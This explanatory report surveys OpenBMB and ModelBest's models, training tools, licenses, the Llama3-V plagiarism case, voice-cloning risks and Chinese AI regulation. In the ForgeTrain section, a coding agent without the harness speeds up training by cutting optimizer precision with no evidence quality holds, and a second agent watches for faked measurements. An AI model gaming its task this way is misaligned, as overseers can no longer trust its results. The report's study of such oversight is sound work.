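| OmniLMM 12B | The model itself (RLAIF-V) | 19.4% → 4.5% | 52.7% → 35.6% |
| GPT-4V, for comparison | Unknown | 13.6% | 45.9% |

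The two result columns come from different tests. The first automatically checks descriptions against a list of common objects. In the second, people looked for errors of every kind, but in only 146 answers per model, so the margin of error is about 8 percentage points either way. LLaVA's lead over GPT-4V on the second test is two answers.

The RLHF-V paper's headline figure, a 34.8% cut in false statements, covers only statements about objects in the human evaluation. The share of answers containing any false statement fell by about a quarter. Fine-tuning Muffin on an existing set of questions about images, without the new corrections, produced half of that drop.

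Neither test counts what an answer leaves out. The RLAIF-V score doesn't either, and a vague answer gives the checker little to reject, although the group kept the chosen and rejected answers about equally long. In an automated comparison with GPT-4V, the OmniLMM model trained with RLAIF-V was more truthful in 58% of cases but better overall in only 28%. A model that checks its own claims will also miss any false claim it confidently rates as true.

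OpenBMB used both RLHF-V and RLAIF-V in its own models. Yu and colleagues applied RLHF-V to OmniLMM-12B. *MiniCPM-V* (2024) reports that the developers used RLAIF-V for MiniCPM-V 2.0, with OmniLMM-12B checking the claims, and for MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5, with a 34-billion-parameter LLaVA-NeXT model checking them. According to *MiniCPM-V 4.5* (2025), they used RLAIF-V again for MiniCPM-V 4.5 and extended it to video, where false statements are especially common.

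### ChatDev and AgentVerse

*ChatDev* (2023) describes a simulated software company in which language models act as chief executive, chief product officer, chief technology officer, programmer, reviewer, designer and tester. They design, code and test the software through a chain of conversations, usually between two agents, with each conversation building on the result of the last. An agent can ask for missing details before it answers, which is meant to reduce invented code. The developers reported that programs were more complete, ran more often and fitted the request better, though a program that runs can still do the wrong thing. The agents tend to build something very simple when the request is vague, so ChatDev suits prototypes best. It also follows a fixed order of work, and *Think-on-Process* (2024) describes an attempt to generate a new order for each project.

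AgentVerse chooses a team of expert agents to suit each task. The agents discuss a plan and carry it out, and an evaluation step decides whether they need another round. *AgentVerse* (2023) compared a single model reasoning step by step, the full procedure with one agent, and the full procedure with a group, which helps separate the value of teamwork from that of the extra steps. The tests covered reasoning, coding, tool use and acting in a simulated world, and groups generally did best. Groups running on the weaker GPT-3.5 sometimes did worse than a single agent because an agent with the right answer accepted mistaken criticism from the others.

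### Data and training code from 2026

ModelBest and OpenBMB released MiniCPM5-2B along with much of the material used to train it. 机器之心's *端侧模型太夯了！面壁智能开源2B「小钢炮」，通用Agent杀到端侧* (2026) describes a tool called UltraX and three new datasets in the UltraData series.

UltraX cleans web text by editing individual passages. The usual filters keep or discard whole pages, so they lose good passages on bad pages. In UltraX, a model with 0.6 billion parameters proposes edits (keep, delete, replace or insert) and an ordinary program applies them, so developers can check every change. In ModelBest's tests, models with 1 billion parameters trained on 16 billion tokens of cleaned text did better than models trained on 20 billion tokens of the original text.

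| Dataset | Contents | Size |
|---|---|---|
| UltraData-Code | Algorithmic code in 11 programming languages, selected from public GitHub projects | About 400 billion tokens |
| | Some of that code reworked into tasks with explanations, solutions and tests | About 150 billion tokens |
| UltraData-SFT-Agent-2609 | Examples of tool use, web search, coding and office work | About 500,000 examples |
| UltraData-RL-2609 | Problems in mathematics, coding, general knowledge and long texts | More than 80,000 examples |

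The last dataset is for reinforcement learning, where the model learns the wrong thing if the answer key is wrong. Its developers removed problems whose answers a program could not check, then those with unreliable answer keys, and finally those that were too easy or too hard for the model to learn from.

Meshy, ModelBest's new reinforcement learning framework, works without the central program that normally coordinates generating answers, scoring them and training the model. Each stage starts when the data it needs appears in a shared queue. Developers can make the stages wait for one another or let them run independently, 智东西 reported.

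JustRL II, the training method released alongside it, addresses a problem in training on long answers. GRPO, a common method, has the model answer a question several times and rewards the answers that beat the group's average. Every token in an answer gets the same credit, which is crude when one bad step spoils a solution of 10,000 tokens. JustRL II adds a critic, a network that estimates along the way how well the answer will turn out, so that training can reward or penalize individual tokens. ModelBest calls the gains significant. The 11-point improvement that OpenBMB reports for MiniCPM5-2B also reflects the later merging of specialist models, so it does not show how much JustRL II contributed.

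### ForgeTrain

*不用人类手写训练框架了！AI自己写代码，训出1B端侧「小钢炮」* (每日新闻摘录, July 2026) described ForgeTrain as the first production-grade training framework written entirely by AI. A training framework is the software that divides the work among chips and carries out each training step. ModelBest had used ForgeTrain in pre-training MiniCPM5-1B. According to the article, ForgeTrain was 10% faster than Nvidia's Megatron, with equal training results.

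He, Zhu and colleagues, mostly from Tsinghua and ModelBest, published the details in *ForgeTrain* in September 2026. They argued that a general framework like Megatron is slower than it could be because it has to serve every model and chip, and that developers can build a separate framework for each case now that AI can write code cheaply.

He's group built a "harness" that runs a coding agent in a loop, keeps the data and software environment fixed, and supplies notes on which optimizations tend to help. Each case also needs a short description of the model and hardware, and a script that runs an existing framework as the reference. The agent then wrote the new framework from scratch, without human help. Most of the named agents were versions of Anthropic's Claude Opus. The framework's own code can fairly be called "written entirely by AI", but it calls libraries written by people, and the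 agent had an existing framework as a reference for correct training.

The checks had two stages. In the first, the agent ran the reference framework, recorded its intermediate values and wrote the tests, which the harness then locked. The new framework had to reproduce every recorded value bit for bit. One version that passed ran at about 80% of Megatron's speed. In the second stage, the agent could merge and reorder calculations, which changes the rounding, so the harness compared whole training runs instead. A second agent looked for faked measurements and altered workloads.

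These precautions were useful. When He's group removed the harness, the agent sped up training by storing the optimizer's numbers in 16 bits instead of 32, with no evidence that the model would train equally well.

All seven frameworks used their chips more efficiently than the references, by between 4.7% and 33.2%. Three frameworks also went through long training runs:

| Model and chip | Speed gain in the long run | Average score, reference | Average score, ForgeTrain |
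|---|---|---|---|
| MiniCPM4 0.5B, Nvidia H100 | 3.4% | 53.16 | 53.84 |
| MiniCPM5 1B, Huawei Ascend 910 | 10.1% | 38.90 | 38.22 |
| MiniCPM5 130M, Huawei Ascend 910 | 8.3% | 22.95 | 23.88 |

The 33.2% gain comes from a faster version of the 130M framework. The version used in the long training run gained 8.3%. The 10% figure in the July article probably refers to the 1B model on Huawei's chips. The baseline there was Huawei's MindSpeed, which uses Megatron's core. On Nvidia chips, the 1B framework beat Megatron itself by 4.7%.

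He and colleagues consider the new frameworks interchangeable with the references because the average scores differ by less than a point. Individual scores differ more: the 1B model did 4.7 points worse on a reasoning test and 4.3 points worse on school mathematics, but 3.5 points better on a programming test. With only one run per framework, these differences could be due to chance, and a few repeats with different random seeds would help to check. The group tested the 8- and 16-billion-parameter models only for speed, and has not yet shown that anyone can maintain a framework like this over time.

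## Terms of release and positions on safety

### Licenses

OpenBMB released its early models under its own license, the General Model License. It covered CPM-Bee, which dates to June 2023 according to the upload history of OpenBMB's *cpm-bee-2b* (2023), and later the first MiniCPM models. Users had to name the source and accept limits on publicity. Businesses had to get authorization or register before using a model commercially.

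OpenBMB called its model "fully open-source" in the model description *CPM-Bee* and said it wanted to make large models accessible to everyone. Commercial authorization was free for individuals and companies, according to the lmlearning.cn blog post *强烈推荐!清华大学100亿参数规模的免费商用授权大模型*. But programmers normally call software open source only if anyone can use it for any purpose without asking permission, so "fully" was an overstatement.

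MiniCPM5 is released under Apache 2.0, a standard software license that meets this definition. Anyone may run, change, redistribute or sell the model without contacting OpenBMB. Those who redistribute it must include the license, keep the existing copyright notices and mark any files they change. The license also covers any patents the contributors hold on the work, but it gives no general right to use OpenBMB's trademarks.

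The change makes it easier for companies to build MiniCPM into a product. It also means ModelBest no longer learns who its commercial users are unless they get in touch.

### What comes with MiniCPM5

OpenBMB publishes much more than the finished weights. For MiniCPM5-2B, its model page offers the following:

| Part | What is there |
|---|---|
| Weights | The final model, plus copies saved after pre-training, mid-training and supervised fine-tuning |
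| Other formats | Compressed versions for ordinary computers and Apple chips, a version for Google's on-device software, and a draft model that speeds up output |
| Pre-training data | Ultra-FineWeb, Ultra-FineWeb-L3, UltraX, UltraData-Code and UltraData-Math |
| Later training data | UltraData-SFT-2605, UltraData-SFT-Agent-2609 and UltraData-RL-2609 |
| Instructions | An outline of the training stages, and guides to running and fine-tuning the model |
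| Not on the page | The 16 specialist models, the proportions of the pre-training mix, and pre-training code |

OpenBMB also published the starting model for its JustRL II training method on the same day, according to DataNorth's *OpenBMB releases MiniCPM5-2B*.

Outside safety researchers can use the saved copies to check at which stage of training a behavior appears. If the final model refuses a request that the pre-trained model answers, a researcher can look for the cause in the published fine-tuning data.

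Repeating the whole training run would be harder. The page has only a short outline of the recipe, and the paper listed for citation is the 2025 MiniCPM4 report. The user Alice39s pointed out in *Tech report link incorrectly points to CPM-4 / 链接错误* that the "tech report" link also led to the previous generation's report.

### The Llama3-V case

In 2024 OpenBMB learned how well an attribution rule works in practice. On May 29, Stanford undergraduates Siddharth Sharma and Aksh Garg and a third developer, Mustafa Aljadery, who was not at Stanford, announced Llama3-V, a model that could read images. They said it had cost less than $500 to train and performed about as well as GPT-4V, OpenAI's image model at the time.

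Users soon noticed a resemblance to MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5, which OpenBMB had built on Meta's Llama 3. A GitHub user called pzc163 described the similarities in a long thread, according to Plagiarism Today's *Stanford University Students Accused of Plagiarizing AI Model*. The two models had nearly the same structure and code, with some variables renamed. They also shared a tokenizer (the component that splits text into tokens), including special symbols that the MiniCPM team had added, according to TechNode's *Stanford AI project authors apologize for plagiarizing Chinese large language model* (2024).

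Llama3-V's developers could have trained their own model using OpenBMB's published code, so shared code does not prove that anyone copied the weights. An account on BestHub, apparently a repost, describes more direct evidence about the weights. It says that someone added a little random noise to MiniCPM's weights, and the resulting model behaved almost exactly like Llama3-V.

The strongest evidence came from the Tsinghua Bamboo Slips, a collection of texts from China's Warring States period, more than 2,200 years ago. The MiniCPM team had spent months scanning the slips and labeling the characters one by one, and had never published the data. On June 2, ModelBest confirmed that Llama3-V could read the characters too. "Even the error examples are the same," Liu Zhiyuan told the news agency Xinhua, as quoted in SHINE's *Stanford AI team apologizes for plagiarizing Chinese university's model*.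 Separately trained models would be unlikely to make the same mistakes, and Llama3-V's developers had no access to the data, so the weights almost certainly came from MiniCPM.

Sharma and Garg admitted the same day that their architecture was "very similar". On June 3 they apologized on X and said they had taken the model down, according to SCMP's *Stanford University team apologises over claims they copied Chinese project*. They said Aljadery had written the code, and that they had promoted it without knowing about OpenBMB's work or checking that it was original.

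ModelBest responded mildly. Li Dahai said he regretted the copying and wanted an open, cooperative and trustworthy community. He also took the copying as a sign that teams abroad valued MiniCPM, although he would have preferred another form of recognition. Liu said the students would deserve credit if they admitted and corrected their mistakes.

Christopher Manning, director of Stanford's AI laboratory, said he had known nothing about the project. He criticized the students' conduct and praised the open-source work around THUNLP, according to Yicai Global's *Stanford AI Team Says Sorry for Plagiarizing LLM Code*. Times Higher Education's *Chinese media turns Stanford AI plagiarism into ‘propaganda’* (2024) reported that Chinese state media were harsher and used the case to attack American research culture.

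OpenBMB received credit within a week, but the conditions were unusually favorable. The developers had put their files online and used their real names, and two of them belonged to a university that cared about its reputation. A company that ran a renamed copy on its own servers would be much harder to catch, because outsiders could see only the model's answers.

The bamboo slips also worked as evidence of copying only because the data was secret. Now that OpenBMB publishes so much of its training data, someone who copied a model could say that theirs was similar because it had learned from the same public text. OpenBMB could prevent this by keeping a small, distinctive set of examples private.

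Apache 2.0 would have allowed most of what the Llama3-V developers did. They could have changed MiniCPM, renamed it and released the result, as long as they kept the notices. It would still have been dishonest to claim that they had trained it themselves for $500.

### What Liu, Li and OpenBMB have said

Liu defended openness during the Llama3-V affair in June 2024, telling a Yicai reporter that AI was developing quickly because people around the world shared algorithms, data and models. In the slides *端侧通用人工智能大模型发展趋势及技术解析*, ModelBest (2024) described OpenBMB's aim as making large models standard, widely available and practical. The company also quoted a developer abroad who had found MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5 very helpful for people with impaired vision, and said it was encouraged by this example of "AI for good".

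Li has argued mainly for running models locally. At the 2026 Beijing auto show, he said that every car should have its own AI system that responds at once and protects privacy (李文瑶, 2026, *2026北京国际车展|“领先海外两年”,中国端侧大模型能否靠汽车出海“反向输出”?*). This argument doesn't depend on open weights, because a carmaker could get the same privacy from a closed model installed in the car.

These statements are about sharing, usefulness and privacy. They don't show what Liu or Li thinks about the risks of AI, including the risk that advanced systems escape human control.

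OpenBMB has addressed risk on its model pages, mostly by making users responsible for it. In *MiniCPM5-1B*, from May 2026, OpenBMB warned that the model might produce inaccurate, biased or unsafe text and told users to apply "appropriate safeguards". For the 2B model in September, it also acknowledged that carefully written prompts, known as jailbreaks, could make the model produce unintended content, and said that no experts had reviewed the model's answers on politics, health, finance or law. Users must set up their own safeguards and label AI-generated content where the law requires it.

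OpenBMB also prohibits "deliberate jailbreaking" of the 2B model and attempts to draw harmful output from it, and says that any such testing is at the user's own risk. Taken literally, the ban would cover safety researchers, who need to do both. It also seems inconsistent with Apache 2.0, which does not restrict what people use a model for. OpenBMB could fix this by adding a sentence that allows good-faith safety testing.

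None of the 34 tests on the 2B page measures safety. They cover coding, mathematics, instruction following, general knowledge, long documents and agent work. The page does not show how often the model refuses dangerous requests or how easily a jailbreak gets around its refusals. ModelBest may have run safety tests without publishing them.

### VoxCPM2 and voice cloning

OpenBMB has been more specific about the misuse of VoxCPM2, a speech model with 2 billion parameters. The model can imitate a person's voice from a short recording, and a user can then change the emotion or pace. The VoxCPM team trained it on more than 2 million hours of speech in 30 languages and released it under Apache 2.0, according to the *VoxCPM2 Technical Report* (2026). On one Nvidia RTX 4090, a gaming graphics card, it produces speech up to about eight times faster than real time.

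VoxCPM2's copies of voices are very close to the originals. The team compared it with up to four other systems in 24 languages, using speaker verification software, which judges whether two recordings come from the same person. The team's table shows VoxCPM2 closest to the original voice in 21 languages, though the text of the report gives 22. In English, its similarity score was 85.4%, compared with 61.3% for the commercial service ElevenLabs. Human listeners heard much less difference between VoxCPM2 and four other open models. They rated its similarity to the real speaker at 4.74 and the others at between 4.65 and 4.71.

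The software result matters for security because some banks and other services use speaker verification to check who is calling. In *VoxCPM* (2025), their paper on the first version, the developers warned that people could use the model to fool voice authentication systems or impersonate someone without consent. They called for better detection of synthetic speech, clear ethical guidelines and ways to report abuse.

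In the VoxCPM documentation, OpenBMB adds fraud and disinformation to the list, forbids illegal or unethical use, and strongly recommends that users label anything they share publicly as AI-generated. It advertises the model as "Commercial-Ready" but further down advises against commercial use without rigorous testing and safety evaluations.

A fraudster will ignore these requests. In the VoxCPM2 report, the team left watermarking (hiding a signal in the sound that software can recognize later), provenance tracking and the detection of cloned voices to future versions. Nine months after its first warning, the team had greatly improved the cloning but had not yet built in these safeguards.

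A watermark would help less in an open model than in a paid online service. If a separate program adds the watermark after the model generates speech, a user can delete that step. Developers can try to train it into the weights instead, but the VoxCPM team also publishes code for further training, and that training might weaken the watermark. But many people who misuse a tool don't modify it, and a watermark would help catch some of them.

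### The July 2026 phone filing

On July 15, 2026, the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, published a list of seven generative AI services for smartphones that had completed registration. This was the first time the regulator had cleared AI made specifically for phones, according to Caixin's *China Clears Mobile AI Models, Paving Way for Apple Intelligence* (2026). The list includes Apple Intelligence, Samsung's Galaxy AI, a version of ByteDance's Doubao for Nubia phones, and services from Huawei, Xiaomi, Oppo and Vivo.

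ModelBest is not on the list but is connected through Samsung, which agreed to install MiniCPM models on several of its flagship phones. The two companies announced the deal on the same day, but ModelBest's exact role in Samsung's system was still undisclosed, according to Cheng in *ModelBest’s on-device AI model is coming to Samsung smartphones*.

中国基金报 went further and described ModelBest as the only large-model company to take part in the filing with on-device model technology. It gave no source, and the claim seems to conflict with the presence of ByteDance's Doubao. Alibaba has also confirmed that its Qwen model will be part of Apple Intelligence in mainland China, though some of Qwen's processing may run on servers. The claim might be true if it refers only to companies that specialize in on-device models.

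The filing requirement comes from *生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法* (2023), China's interim measures on generative AI, which took effect in August 2023. The lawyers 解 and 赵 (2023) explained in *生成式人工智能服务算法备案和安全评估要求初步分析* that Article 17 requires a service that could influence public opinion or mobilize people to undergo a security assessment and file its algorithm with the regulator. They also reported that a leading app store removed nearly 100 ChatGPT-related apps in July 2023 for lacking the permits required in China. A company without a filing may therefore be unable to reach the public.

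The law firm 植德律师事务所, in its *人工智能月刊* (July 2026), described the purpose of the Article 17 process as making sure that services are safe and comply with the rules, and giving the regulator basic information so that it can spot problems early. The duty applies to services that could influence the public, so a model's ability to help with a cyberattack, for example, doesn't by itself bring it under Article 17. A service can complete the process without publishing test results, so a buyer of a Samsung phone learns only that the service is registered.

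The filing also covers only a service, not every use of the model inside it. The measures apply to organizations that offer generative AI to the public in mainland China, and exempt those that develop or use the technology without doing so. Galaxy AI clearly falls under them. Someone who downloads MiniCPM from Hugging Face and runs it on a private laptop isn't offering a public service, and Samsung's registration gives no information about how that copy behaves.

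Other Chinese rules can still apply to open releases. Separate regulations on synthetic media, in force since January 2023, cover voice generation and apply to companies that supply the technology as well as those that run a service. Both may have to file their algorithms, according to *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* (解, 任 and 周, 2026). The law firm's monthly reported that regulators took down nine open-source datasets, along with many apps and websites, in a campaign that began in April 2026. It did not name the datasets.

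### Open weights and small models

A panel of developers from Alibaba, DeepSeek and MiniMax, but not ModelBest, discussed the general case against open weights at the World Internet Conference in Wuzhen in November 2026. Liu Dayiheng, who leads work on Alibaba's Qwen language models, said that a company cannot recall an open model or repair every copy once people have downloaded it. Others can also get around its built-in safeguards, and no outside layer of protection exists to stop them. 贾 (2026) reported the discussion for China Youth Daily in *在乌镇，对话开源AI的未来*.

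Small models make some of this worse. A company that runs a chatbot on its servers can filter requests, watch for abuse and block accounts, but a model on a laptop has no such supervision unless the owner installs it. Removing safeguards by further training also takes less computing power for a model with 2 billion parameters than for one with hundreds of billions. With MiniCPM5, a user who wants a model without the later training can download the copy saved before it.

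A model installed by a phone maker is easier to control. Samsung can add its own filters and replace a faulty model through a software update, though neither step affects the copies on Hugging Face.

The lack of supervision is closely tied to the main benefit, privacy. ModelBest's car assistant, SuperMate, watches for a tired driver or a child doing something dangerous in the back seat. Most families would probably not want that video sent to a company's servers. However, as 郑 (2026) described in *面壁智能启动IPO辅导*, phones often use a mixed system in which the local model handles simple requests and passes harder ones to the cloud. Only the requests that stay on the phone get the full benefit. The research institute 赛迪研究院 (2025) also counted strong privacy among the defining features of on-device models in *端侧大模型安全风险与治理研究*, but warned of risks to the data, the model and the algorithm on the device.

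Open weights also help people find faults in models. A university group with one graphics card can more freely test an open 2B model than a closed one, running it thousands of times, searching for prompts that break it and publishing the results. Liu Dayiheng made a similar point in Wuzhen and added that defenders can use open models too.

The best reason not to worry much about MiniCPM5-2B is its poor factual recall, which limits the help it could give with a dangerous project. Far more capable models are also already available to download, including Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters. That assessment could change. Liu Dayiheng opposed grading models by risk at release partly because better training methods may later bring out abilities that nobody has noticed. MiniCPM5-2B is a small example, since its last two training steps clearly improved it, and outsiders now have the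 earlier version and much of the training data.

VoxCPM2's small size offers no such protection, because imitating a voice doesn't require a model that knows chemistry or can plan for days. A scammer can already use it on a home computer to sound like someone's daughter on the phone. A technical safeguard is more overdue for VoxCPM2 than for anything else OpenBMB has released.
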